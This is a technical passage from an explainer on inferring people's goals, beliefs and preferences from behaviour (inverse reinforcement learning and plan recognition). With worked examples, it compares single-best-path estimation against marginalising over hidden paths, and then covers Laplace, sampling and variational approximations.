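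Even an accurate simulation of the past has limits as a guide to values. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so its state is a poor guide to how clean he would like it. Shah and colleagues point out that people prefer an atmosphere with oxygen in it, but RLSP would not infer this, because people did nothing to put the oxygen there.

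### Guessing a goal from a snapshot

RLSP assumes that Alice had just finished what she was doing when the robot arrived. If it arrived the evening before her holiday and saw suitcases in the hall, it might conclude that she likes having them there. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen et al., 2023) drops this assumption and infers a person's goal from a snapshot taken at any point on the way to it. The method sums over every possible starting point and over paths of every length, before and after the snapshot. It weights each path in inverse proportion to its length, because a snapshot taken at a random moment is less likely to catch any particular point on a long path.

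Lopez-Brau and colleagues earlier simulated whole journeys and discarded those that missed the observed position. This took more than 300,000 simulated journeys per goal on a 7 × 7 grid. Chandra and colleagues instead start at the observed position and trace paths backwards, much as graphics programs trace light from the camera back to the lamp. They favour likely previous steps and reweight the paths to correct for this. They stop at random to avoid tracing for ever. If a path has a 90% chance of continuing at each step, they divide its weight by 0.9 each time it continues, which keeps the average correct.

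They report comparable results with ten samples per goal. They checked this by measuring the distance between the ten-sample answer and their own 1,000-sample answer, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The distance was 0.03 to 0.05 on the simple grid, 0.11 to 0.16 when the person had to fetch keys to open doors, and 0.36 in a letter-block task where someone leaves a word unfinished because of a fire alarm. Ten samples give a rough estimate in the letter-block task, although discarding failed journeys did far worse, at 0.99.

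Chandra and colleagues also recruited 200 people for each experiment and asked them to make the same inferences. The model's answers correlated strongly with theirs. For instance, when the figure in the snapshot stood beside a green key, the model and the participants both inferred that it wanted the blue gem behind the locked door.

In another example, not tested on people, a hungry student walks past a Korean food truck to look behind a wall. The student may dislike Korean food and be looking for something else, may know that a Lebanese truck is there and prefer it, or may wrongly expect to find a Mexican one. The model gives some probability to each explanation, whereas a learner that kept only one would have to commit to one set of tastes.

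More recent work on inferring goals tends to start with more evidence. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) describes a program that converts a series of images into states and actions before it infers goals or preferences. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), people saw someone act on a set of blocks and judged which of two final arrangements that person intended. The model's inferences about goals and actions had a correlation of 0.88 with people's judgements. Agreement with human observers, here and in Chandra and colleagues' experiments, shows that a model reaches similar conclusions, but observers can be wrong about what a stranger wants.

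## What if the hidden sequence is in the person's mind?

A learner that observes every step the commuter takes still can't observe her plans, beliefs or changes of mind. Each of these can be a hidden sequence z, so the learner can again keep the most probable sequence or sum over all possible sequences.

### Scoring a goal by its cheapest plan

Plan recognition means working out someone's goal, and how they intend to reach it, from some of their actions. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, do this with a planner, a program that finds an optimal sequence of actions for reaching a goal. They keep a goal only if one of its optimal plans contains the observed actions in the same order. In their example, where optimal means shortest, someone starts in room A and may be heading for room C, I or K. The observer sees a move from A to B and later one from F to G. I and K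 each have a shortest route that includes both moves, but C has none, so they rule out C.

This test assumes that people never waste a step. A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced it with a score. For each goal G, the planner runs twice. It finds c(G, O), the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O, and c(G, not O), the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't. A Boltzmann formula turns the two costs into a likelihood:

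P(O | G) = exp(−β c(G, O)) / [exp(−β c(G, O)) + exp(−β c(G, not O))]

The second run matters because support for a goal should depend on how well it predicts the observations, not just on whether it is compatible with them. Suppose a street grid has three shops, one due north of a person, one to the northwest and one to the northeast, and the person's first step is north. That step begins a shortest route to each shop, so the 2009 test can't separate them. But starting in any other direction would add two steps to the route to the shop due north, while a person going to one of the other shops could start west or east without lengthening the route. At β = 1, the step therefore has a likelihood of 88% given the shop due north and 50% given either of the others.

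Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that the formula is an approximation, because the true likelihood is a sum over all plans and they assume that its largest term dominates. In their example, a goal has four equally good plans, only one of which contains the observed actions. Their formula gives the observations a likelihood of 50%, although someone choosing among the four plans with equal probability would produce them only 25% of the time.

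The error can also go the other way. Suppose the commuter is equally likely to be going to the library or the café, and a camera sees her enter the park. The quickest way to the library is by road and costs 4, but six different routes through the park cost 5 each. The café has one route through the park and one by road, and both cost 5. With β = 1:

| Method | Score for the library | Score for the café | Probability of the library |
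|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest plan with the park against cheapest without | 27% | 50% | 35% |
| Probability of the single most probable plan that fits | 11% | 50% | 19% |
| Sum over all plans that fit | 69% | 50% | 58% |

Someone going to the library would usually cross the park, because there are so many good ways to do it. Each of those ways is slightly worse than the road, though, so both methods that look only at the best plan favour the café. (The sum is right only if she treats the six routes as separate options. If they are really one path with trivial variations, the 27% is the better figure, as in Bobu and colleagues' experiment.)

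*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) describes a program that combines the two approaches. It gives every observed action a Boltzmann probability, but it values each action by the best plan that could follow. An action that leaves six equally good plans open is therefore valued no more highly than an action that leaves only one.

In Ramírez and Geffner's own tests, the approximation worked well. They hid a plan, revealed some of its actions and asked which goal it served. When the planner found optimal plans and at least half the actions were visible, the true goal always ranked first or tied for first in all six families of problems. But in four of those families the hidden plan was itself optimal, which suits a method that looks for optimal plans.

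### Using many plans

Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea (2016), in *Plan Recognition as Planning Revisited*, generate a set of plans and add up the probabilities of those that reach each goal. They score each plan by its cost, and allow for unreliable observations by adding 2 for each event the plan would have caused that the observer should have seen but didn't, and 4 for each observation the plan fails to explain.

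They compared two versions of this method with Ramírez and Geffner's on more than 1,000 problems. The table shows how often each method gave the true goal either the highest probability or a probability above 5%.

| Method | All problems | Problems with two irrelevant observations added |
|---|---|---|
| 50 plans chosen to differ from one another | 83% | 79% |
| The 1,000 cheapest plans | 60% | 46% |
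| Ramírez and Geffner's cheapest plans | 59% | 35% |

These figures look like a clear win for using many plans, but several things changed at once. Ramírez and Geffner's method has no way to discard an irrelevant observation, so it can rule out the true goal because of one stray reading. The penalties may explain much of the gap. The 5% threshold also rewards a method for spreading its probability widely. In one family of problems with only two possible goals, and with a complete and accurate record, the cheapest-plan method put the true goal first every time. The 50 varied plans did so 56% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. (The search for 1,000 plans, meanwhile, often ran out of time in another family.)

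The formula for combining the plans also differs greatly from a Boltzmann sum. It weights each plan by 1 minus its share of the total cost of all the plans found, sometimes with a scaling constant. If one plan costs 10 and 49 others cost 20, the first plan gets only 1% more weight than each of the others, whereas a Boltzmann model with β = 1 would give it 22,000 times as much. So a goal's probability is roughly the share of the discovered plans that reach it, which depends heavily on how the program searched.

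Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, come closer to true marginalisation. They model a person who plans a little way ahead, acts, and plans again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The length of each search is random and hidden, and so is the partial plan it produces. The probability of a goal is a sum over all the hidden states, actions and plans. There are far too many to list, so their program approximates the sum with a set of weighted guesses:

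1. Each guess starts with a goal drawn from the prior.
2. When a new observation arrives, the program extends a guess's plan if it has run out, and otherwise lets the plan continue.
3. It multiplies the weight of each guess by the probability that the guess gave to the observation.
4. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, it drops the weak ones and copies the strong ones, then proposes some new goals and plans in case it dropped the right one.
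5. The probability of a goal is the total weight of the guesses that contain it.

In one example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a player wants a blue gem behind locked doors but uses a key too early and can no longer reach it. No successful plan for the gem contains that move, so an optimal-plan method would give the gem a probability of zero. Their program infers that the player wanted the gem and planned badly. They report high accuracy on many kinds of problem, often with orders of magnitude less computation than Bayesian IRL. That baseline models people as noisy but doesn't represent their plans, so the result supports modelling how people plan, but it doesn't test whether one inferred plan would have done as well as many.

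*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) later extended the approach to goals too numerous to list. When someone puts a block marked "i" on one marked "n", the program proposes words such as "pink" as possible goals, then tests them by simulating plans.

### What did she think was true?

A plan that looks foolish may be sensible given what the person believed. Bayesian theory-of-mind models, which cognitive scientists use to describe how people understand each other, infer goals and beliefs together. Inverse rational control, a method from neuroscience, assumes that a person or animal acts rationally according to its own model of the world, which may be wrong. It infers both the rewards and that model's assumptions.

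In both cases the hidden sequence is a series of beliefs. At each time t the person receives some private information x_t, such as a glimpse of a shop window, and updates a belief b_t. The person's action depends on that belief. If φ stands for the person's assumptions about the world, and s_t for the true state, which the learner can see, the likelihood is proportional to

Σ_x Π_t p(x_t | s_t) π(a_t | b_t; θ, φ)

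The sum covers every series of private observations the person might have had, each of which produces a series of beliefs. If beliefs take a limited number of values, the forward-backward algorithm can compute this sum the same way it does for street corners.

Suppose the commuter walks past a bakery that is open. If she likes its bread and thinks it is open, she goes in 90% of the time. If she dislikes the bread or thinks the bakery has closed down, she goes in 10% of the time. There is a 30% chance that she has heard a false rumour of its closure, with 6% for each of the past five days. The learner starts with even odds on whether she likes the bread, and sees her walk past, first on one morning and then on nine more. Nobody corrects the rumour. The probability that she likes the bread is then:

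| Learner | After one morning | After ten mornings |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes that she knows the bakery is open | 10% | Almost 0% |
| Keeps the most probable history of her beliefs | 10% | 8% |
| Sums over all the histories | 27% | 23% |

The first learner mistakes a false belief for a dislike. The second undercounts false beliefs because it splits the rumour into five histories, one for each possible day, much as the map divided the streets in the muddy shoes example. Summing over the histories avoids this problem but can't settle the question, and a thousand more mornings would leave the probability at 23%. The learner would find out much more by telling her that the bakery is open and watching what she does next.

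Different combinations of beliefs and rewards can also explain the same behaviour. A thirsty mouse may check a tap because it thinks the tap works half the time and values a drink at 2, or because it thinks the tap works a quarter of the time and values a drink at 4. Either way, checking has an expected value of 1. Summing over the mouse's possible beliefs at each moment won't distinguish these explanations if the experiment always offers the same choice.

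Not every method allows the person's model of the world to be wrong. In *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, Ramírez and Geffner infer the goals of someone who sees only part of the world. They assume that the observer and this person share the same model of how the world works, so the person can be uncertain or unlucky but can't start from mistaken assumptions. In *Epistemic Plan Recognition*, Shvo, Klassen and colleagues (2020) represent the person's beliefs in a formal logic and use planners that can reason about them.

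### People who are still learning

Beliefs also change because people learn from experience. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) simulates people who start with no idea how good each action is and revise their estimates after each attempt. For any candidate θ, an observer can replay the attempts it saw, work out what the person would have learned from them, and check whether the next choices fit, so it doesn't need to sum over possible estimates.

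A beginner's choices can reveal more about their preferences than an expert's. In one of Giles and Chan's examples, a person chooses between two buttons that deliver an apple or a banana. If both buttons deliver each fruit half the time, an expert has no reason to favour either button, so their choices don't show which fruit they prefer. A beginner who happens to get their favourite fruit tends to press the same button again, and this change in behaviour reveals their preference.

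Giles and Chan also built a problem with four reward functions that differ by potential shaping, so an expert would behave identically under all of them. The observer learned nothing about which reward function was the true one from watching experts, but became almost certain of it after watching enough attempts by a beginner with β = 5.

But the observer has to know that the person is learning. In a 5 × 5 grid with 25 possible reward functions, an observer that treated a beginner as an expert raised the probability of the true function only slightly above the initial 4%, even after 181 attempts. The beginner's early attempts misled the observer most, which supports the common approach of letting people practise before recording them. An observer that treated an expert as a beginner also did badly. One that modelled learning, but with the wrong settings, still did well in most cases. The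 learners were all simulated and followed simple update rules, so this result may not hold for people, whose learning is less regular.

### Aims that change along the way

Traditional IRL fits one reward function to the whole record of behaviour. That works poorly for a mouse that heads for water, drinks and then goes home, because a reward that explains the first half of the trip makes the second half look like a mistake. Several recent methods, most of them tested on mice, let the reward change over time.

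*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SWIRL, a method that models an animal as switching between a few hidden aims, each with its own reward function. The chance of switching depends on the current aim and on where the animal is. For example, a mouse that has just drunk is likely to look for something else while it is near the water, and may be thirsty again by the time it is far away. The reward can also depend on the last few places the animal visited.

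SWIRL uses EM to sum over possible sequences of aims. Ke and colleagues report that it outperformed versions without history dependence, both in simulation and on two animal datasets.

An earlier method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, also sums over the paths with forward-backward. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) introduced it as an alternative to dynamic IRL, which models the reward as a mixture of a few maps of the maze whose proportions drift smoothly. Dynamic IRL seems to estimate a single path of these proportions. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, say that it solves one planning problem for each time step, which is the computation needed to evaluate one path rather than average over many. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) likewise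 recovers one set of reward weights for each moment.

Estimating only the most probable sequence of aims tends to miss short changes of mind. Suppose the commuter keeps her current aim from one hour to the next with probability 0.9 and switches to her only other aim with probability 0.1. For one hour, her actions are 20 times more probable under the other aim, but she clearly had the first aim before and after. A change lasting one hour requires two switches, which is (0.9/0.1)² = 81 times less probable than keeping the first aim throughout. The posterior probability of the change is therefore 20 / (20 + 81), or about 20%. Over 100 such hours, marginalisation gives an expected count of about 20 changes, while single-trajectory estimation counts none. Hard EM would then infer that she rarely changes her aim, and would require even stronger evidence to detect a change.

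Sheng and colleagues' own method, PRISM, uses a neural network that takes the record so far and gives a probability for each aim at the current step. In this model, the aims at different steps are independent given the record, so the sum over paths splits into a small sum at each step. They tested it on ten thirsty mice that explored a maze of 127 junctions and end points for seven hours in the dark. The method found three aims, which they identified as seeking water, going home and exploring. SWIRL had found similar aims.

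PRISM predicted held-out behaviour better than SWIRL, with a log-likelihood of −0.65 against −0.73. If these are averages per step, the typical predicted probability of the mouse's actual move rose from 48% to 52%. Some of that gain may not come from better prediction. As Sheng and colleagues describe the maze experiment, the network's input at each step includes the action taken at that step, and the method then uses the network's output to score how well it predicts the same action.

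Nobody knows a mouse's true rewards, so a grid test in the same paper is more informative about preferences. In this test, a simulated traveller heads for a goal but becomes more likely to give up each time it hits a barrier. PRISM predicted its moves best, with an older method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, close behind. But the older method recovered the values behind the "giving up" aim less accurately, because its switching rule did not account for how many barriers the traveller had hit. Two methods can therefore predict moves almost equally well but infer different preferences. Both methods in this test summed over the paths, so the difference came from the model of switching.

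### Futures that the person imagines

The hidden sequences discussed so far cover the same period as the recorded behaviour. Reward models are often trained on people's comparisons of two short clips of behaviour, and people making these comparisons may also judge what they think would happen after each clip ends.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, illustrate this with a robot that should reach some treasure quickly and loses 1 point per step. One clip shows it taking a single step to the left edge of a grid, and the other shows it taking two steps. If viewers counted only the steps shown, they would always choose the first clip, which loses 1 point instead of 2. But a viewer who thinks the left edge is a dead end will prefer the second. A viewer who thinks the grid wraps round, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right near the treasure,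 will prefer the first.

Now suppose the grid doesn't wrap round but the viewer thinks it does. A learner that knows the real layout, and assumes that the viewer knows it too, can explain the choice only by inferring a large reward at the left edge. To avoid this, Marklund and Van Roy score a clip by

Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)

where V(s_T) is how well the viewer expects things to go from the last state onwards. The learner fits r and V separately, so V can absorb the mistaken belief. It also doesn't have to work out which future the viewer imagined, or whether the viewer averaged over many futures or pictured just one.

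The evidence that people judge clips this way is indirect. Marklund and Van Roy cite a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, whose model counted only the reward within each clip. The rewards it learned from human choices seemed to anticipate later rewards, as one would expect if the viewers were looking ahead. Marklund and Van Roy's own viewers were simulated. Two of them wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5 × 5 grid, but one believed the robot could walk through the walls. After about 15,000 comparisons, the learner recovered roughly the same reward function from both, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

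Whether the learner can separate r from V depends on which clips the viewer compares. If the outcome of each action is certain, we can add ψ(s′) − ψ(s) to the reward for every step and subtract ψ from V. Each clip's score then changes only by −ψ at its starting state. When both clips in every pair start from the same place, this change cancels, and the learner can't distinguish a viewer who likes the left edge from one who thinks it leads to the treasure. In Marklund and Van Roy's experiments, the clips started in random places. They found that learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state, because V then cancels and the viewer's beliefs about the future no longer affect the choice.

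## What changes when movement is continuous?

Most of the hidden sequences so far were made up of separate places, moves or beliefs, and each sequence had its own probability. A real walk is a curve, and the probability that the commuter follows one exact curve is zero. A continuous quantity has a probability density instead. The chance that it falls in a narrow interval is the density multiplied by the interval's width. "Most probable" therefore means "highest density", and density depends on the scale of measurement.

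The posterior mode for θ had the same weakness, since it changed when θ was expressed as a route weight. The mode of a hidden quantity also depends on the scale used. Suppose the commuter covers an unrecorded stretch at w times her usual speed, and z = ln w has a standard normal distribution. The density of z peaks at 0, which is her usual speed (w = 1), but the density of w peaks at 0.37 times her usual speed. If the learner works in minutes per kilometre, the density peaks at 0.37 times her usual time per kilometre, which is 2.7 times her usual speed. The beliefs are the same in all three cases, so the probability that she went at between half and twice her usual speed is 51% on every scale.

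*Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) gives the general formula, which multiplies the density by a factor for how much the change of scale stretches or squeezes each region. *Invariant Bayesian estimation on manifolds* concludes that the highest-density estimate depends on "the whim of the person making the estimate", and proposes measuring density against a natural scale derived from the model. Marginalisation over a hidden path doesn't need such a scale, because the integral that replaces the sum, ∫ p(y, z | θ) dz, has the same value on every scale.

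### Comparing curves by the tubes around them

One way to compare two curves is to draw a thin tube around each and ask which tube the person is more likely to stay inside. Dutra, Teixeira and Aguirre (2014), in *Maximum a Posteriori State Path Estimation*, define the most probable path this way. They study movement that follows

dX = f(X) dt + dW

In a short time dt, the position X changes by f(X) dt, which is the movement the model expects, plus random noise with variance dt. As the tubes get thinner, the probability of staying near a curve φ becomes proportional to e^A(φ) times the density of its starting point. A is the Onsager–Machlup functional, which in one dimension is

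A(φ) = −½ ∫ [(φ̇ − f(φ))² + f′(φ)] dt

Here φ̇ is the speed along the curve. The first term penalises departures from the expected movement. The second penalises places where f′ is positive, because small disturbances grow there and soon carry the person out of the tube.

A program usually has to divide time into short steps. The Euler scheme works out the expected movement from the position at the start of each step, while the trapezoidal scheme averages the expected movement at the start and the end. Dutra and colleagues prove that the two schemes can give different paths however short the steps are. As the steps shrink, the trapezoidal estimate converges to the path that maximises A plus the fit to the data. The Euler estimate converges to the path that maximises the same sum without the f′ term, which is the path the most probable noise would produce.

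In their example, f(x) = tanh x, so the expected movement is always away from zero. The person starts near zero, and five time units later a noisy reading puts her at 1.5. For this f, the most probable path is a straight line that is at 0.82 halfway through. The Euler limit is at only 0.17 by then, because it stays near zero for a long time before the drift carries it outwards. Both represent a real path poorly, since a real path is typically about 1.1 units from the straight line at the halfway point.

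Dutra and colleagues also simulated an oscillating system 2,000 times at each setting. The two estimates often differed but were about equally accurate, and the researchers leave the choice between them to the user. *Recursive state estimation via approximate modal paths* (2025) likewise treats the most probable path as one of several ways to estimate where something was.

The choice of scheme matters more for estimating preferences, because f then depends on θ. Suppose the commuter cycles along a lane and steers back towards the middle with strength θ, so f(x) = −θx. She starts in the middle, and nobody records where she rides for the next T minutes. The best-scoring path stays in the middle throughout. It scores zero for every θ under the Euler scheme, but θT/2 under the trapezoidal scheme, because f′ = −θ. A single-trajectory learner will therefore learn nothing from the empty record under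 the Euler scheme, but infer an infinitely strong preference under the trapezoidal scheme. Under marginalisation, the total probability is 1 for every θ with either scheme.

*The Onsager–Machlup functional for data assimilation* (Sugiura, 2017) reports numerical experiments on fitting simulations to observations, and the results agree with this account. The f′ term is needed to find the most probable path, but a program that uses the Euler scheme to give each path a probability can leave it out.

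The most probable path doesn't always converge as the record grows, either. Chigansky and Ritov give an example with continuous hidden states in which it never does. They prove that it does converge if the densities for movement and observation curve downwards strongly enough on a log scale.

### How much does she care about the middle of the lane?

Suppose a sensor measures the commuter's position once a day. Her penalty for being z metres from the middle of the lane is θz²/2 units, so θ is how much she cares about staying in the middle. In a Boltzmann model with β = 1, z is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/θ. The sensor's reading, y, is z plus noise of variance 1. Over many days, the mean of y² is 5.

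The readings have variance 1/θ + 1. Under marginalisation, the likelihood is highest when this variance equals 5, so the estimate is θ = 0.25, which means she is typically about 2 metres from the middle.

Single-trajectory estimation maximises the joint density over z and θ together. For one day, its logarithm is

ln p(y, z | θ) = ½ ln θ − ½ θz² − ½ (y − z)² + constant

If the learner sets z = 0 on every day, the second term vanishes, the third doesn't depend on θ, and the first grows without limit as θ rises. So whatever the readings are, the joint estimate of θ is infinite, whereas Neyman and Scott's was finite. The learner concludes that the rider rides exactly down the middle and cares infinitely about doing so. It attributes the readings' mean square of 5 entirely to sensor noise, even though it is given the variance of that noise, which is 1.

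Turner, Berkes and Sahani (2008), in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time-series models*, found the same failure when they applied hard EM to a model with hidden quantities that change over time. Hard EM drove the variance of the hidden noise to zero. They explain that the density is infinitely high there, but the peak is so narrow that it adds almost nothing to an integral. The manual for the statistical program Stan lists unbounded densities among its *Problematic Posteriors* because they have no highest point for an optimiser to find.

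A program might still return a sensible-looking value of θ. If we choose the best z for each θ, the average score per day has a local peak at θ = 0.38. Hard EM reaches this peak if it starts below θ = 2.62, but if it starts above 2.62, θ grows without limit. When the mean of y² is below 4, there is no local peak, and θ grows without limit from every starting point.

Changing the units of the hidden deviation changes the answer completely:

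| Scale for the hidden deviation | Joint estimate of θ |
|---|---|
| Metres (z) | ∞ |
| Multiples of her typical deviation (z√θ) | 0 |
| Multiples of the learner's remaining uncertainty about z (z√(1 + θ)) | 0.25 |

On the second scale, the learner can explain any reading by assuming that her typical deviation is enormous, so it concludes that she doesn't care about the middle at all. The third scale gives the same answer as marginalisation. *Maximum Likelihood Imputation* (2022) constructs such a scale for a model in which people or groups have hidden characteristics. It shows that joint maximisation can give the maximum-likelihood variances on the new scale but not on the usual one. But finding the right scale requires knowing how uncertain z is at each θ, which a single best path doesn't provide.

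### Correcting for the width of the peak

Laplace's approximation supplies this missing information. It finds the highest point ẑ of the joint density, fits a bell curve there and uses the area under the bell curve in place of the integral:

ln p(y | θ) ≈ ln p(y, ẑ | θ) − ½ ln det(−H) + (d/2) ln 2π

Here d is the number of hidden quantities, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of ln p(y, z | θ) with respect to z, taken at ẑ. The determinant of −H is large when the peak is narrow. Single-trajectory scoring keeps only the first term on the right, which would be harmless if the determinant were the same for every θ. In the lane example −H = 1 + θ, so the peak gets narrower as θ rises. Leaving out constants, the average scores per day are:

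| θ | Single-trajectory score | Determinant term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1.19 | −0.11 | −1.30 |
| 1 | −1.25 | −0.35 | −1.60 |
| 100 | −0.17 | −2.31 | −2.48 |
| 10,000 | 2.11 | −4.61 | −2.50 |

The determinant term cancels the unlimited growth, and the total is highest at 0.25. Laplace's approximation is exact here because everything is normal.

*A sequential reduction method for inference in generalized linear mixed models* (2013) cites a result from Shun and McCullagh that, for the approximation to be reliable in other models, the number of hidden quantities should grow more slowly than the cube root of the number of observations. A path with a new hidden position for every reading breaks this rule, and the approximate likelihood may then have the wrong shape. The approximation also covers only one peak. If the commuter can pass a fallen tree on the left or the right, a bell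 curve fitted to the left-hand paths leaves out the right-hand ones.

### Laplace's approximation in inverse optimal control

Engineers often call IRL with continuous movement inverse optimal control. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, use Laplace's approximation, but for a different integral. Their learner sees the whole demonstration. In maximum-entropy IRL, the probability of the demonstrated actions u is e^r(u), where r(u) is the total reward, divided by the integral of the same quantity over every path the person could have taken. That integral is intractable when a robot arm has many joints. They approximate r by a quadratic around the demonstration, which gives

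ln p(u | θ) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ ln det(−H) − (d/2) ln 2π

where g and H are now the first and second derivatives of the total reward with respect to the d action variables. The score is high when the demonstration lies near the top of a steep peak in the reward.

If the learner could see the commuter's true deviations, with a mean square of 4, the formula would give −2θ + ½ ln θ plus a constant, which is highest at θ = 0.25. The determinant term has the opposite sign from before because the integral is now in the denominator. Without that term, the formula would give −2θ, which is highest at θ = 0, and the learner would conclude that she doesn't care about accuracy. When the deviations are hidden, the same omission makes the learner overestimate how much she cares.

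Levine and Koltun's method looks only at small changes to the demonstration, so it can learn from someone who takes every turn perfectly but chooses a poor route overall. In a navigation test with such demonstrations, it converged to the correct policy, while an earlier maximum-entropy method, which assumes that demonstrators choose good routes, did not. Adding joints to a simulated robot arm didn't noticeably reduce the quality of the rewards that Levine and Koltun's method learned. The earlier method had to divide the arm's positions into a grid, which became impossible with more than two joints.

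They also recorded people driving in a simulator in several styles. For an aggressive style, the learned reward produced an average speed of 158.1 km/h, compared with 158.2 for the human. For tailgating, it produced 97.5 km/h, compared with 115.3. The drivers' true rewards were unknown, so these figures measure only how closely the method imitated their driving. The method also needs reward features that change smoothly and movement without random disturbances, and it does not use any information that the choice of route could reveal.

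### Averaging over sampled paths

A learner can approximate either integral by sampling. The simplest way to handle a hidden path is to draw many paths from the model at the current θ and average the probability that each gives to the readings. This wastes more samples as the record grows. If a random path has an even chance of passing close enough to each reading, about one in a thousand will fit ten readings and one in a million will fit twenty. Researchers therefore guide the samples. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues copied their best guesses, and the learned backward simulations started from the observed state.

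Langevin sampling guides them with gradients. It takes a whole path and repeatedly moves it a small step towards higher density, adding random noise each time:

z ← z + (δ²/2) ∇ ln p(z | y, θ) + δ × noise

where δ sets the size of the step. Without the noise, the path would climb to the nearest peak and stop. With it, the path keeps moving and, given enough small steps, visits each region in proportion to its probability.

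*Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) uses Langevin sampling to learn the costs behind driving demonstrations. As in Levine and Koltun's work, the demonstration is observed and the integral covers its alternatives, but this method samples them instead of using a quadratic approximation. A version that needs less computation finds one optimal path instead of sampling. In the lane example, this version would again drive θ to zero, because the best alternative has no deviation. To avoid long sampling runs, the paper also trains a second model to propose good starting paths.

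Sampling can fail without warning when the hidden paths form separate groups. A sampler that starts with paths to the left of the fallen tree may never cross to the right, because every path in between hits the tree. According to Stan's manual, all known methods become ineffective when the number of peaks grows fast enough.

A sampler's difficulties can, however, be a useful sign that the data don't determine the parameters. In one example from the manual, the data determine only the sum of two unknowns, as with Alice's two possible reasons for using a battery. With no proper prior, Stan gave an interval from about −2,300 to 6,000 for one of the unknowns, and separate runs gave very different results, but it still estimated the sum as 0.16. With a wide normal prior, the interval shrank to between −12 and 12, and the runs gave similar results. An optimiser would have returned just one of the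 many equally good pairs of values.

### Fitting a simpler distribution

Variational methods replace sampling with optimisation, but they optimise a distribution Q over hidden paths instead of one path. They use the function J(Q, θ) from Neal and Hinton's account of EM. J equals the marginal score minus the KL divergence from Q to the true posterior. The learner restricts Q to a convenient family, such as normal distributions, and raises J by adjusting Q and θ in turn. This is often much faster than sampling, but the estimate of θ can move towards values at which the family fits the posterior well.

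In the lane example, a normal Q with an adjustable width recovers θ = 0.25 exactly. If the program instead fixes the variance of Q at 0.1, when the true posterior variance is 0.8, the estimate is 0.35. The estimate is now finite because even a little uncertainty about z penalises a huge θ, but a Q that is too narrow still leads the program to overestimate how much she cares.

The most common simplification treats the hidden quantities at different times as independent. Turner and colleagues show that uncertainty then fails to spread from one time to the next. Suppose each day's hidden deviation is 0.9 times the previous day's plus noise of variance 1. With no readings, the true variance on any day is 5.3, but this approximation gives 0.55. The error is worst when the days are closely linked, which is also when the approximation gives its smallest variance.

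They then used a small model they could solve exactly to test how well three variational approximations recovered the strength of the link between time steps. All three underestimated it, as did hard EM. When they estimated the sensor noise instead, hard EM's estimate went to zero, while the variational estimates stayed above zero. The crudest variational approximation was sometimes the least biased, because the bias depends on how much the gap between J and the marginal score varies with θ, not on how large the gap is.

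Sampling can reduce this bias. *Scalable Bayesian Learning for State Space Models using Variational Inference* (2018) builds its approximation from a set of weighted sample paths. In a two-dimensional test, the bias in the estimated link shrank as the number of samples rose from 1 to 100, though each update required more computation.

The software *NoLimits.jl* (2026) offers several of these approximations together. It fits models in which each individual has hidden characteristics, and its estimators approximate the marginal likelihood when the exact integral is intractable.

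Recent IRL research uses variational methods mainly for uncertainty about rewards, not hidden paths. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an objective that balances fit to the demonstrations against closeness to a prior, because the integral over all reward functions is usually intractable. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises a 2021 method by Chan and van der Schaar for overconfidence. To save computation, that method learns a distribution over rewards but only a single estimate of each action's value. Those estimates imply a single policy, so the method leaves out uncertainty about which policy is best, and its distribution over rewards is far narrower than the true posterior.
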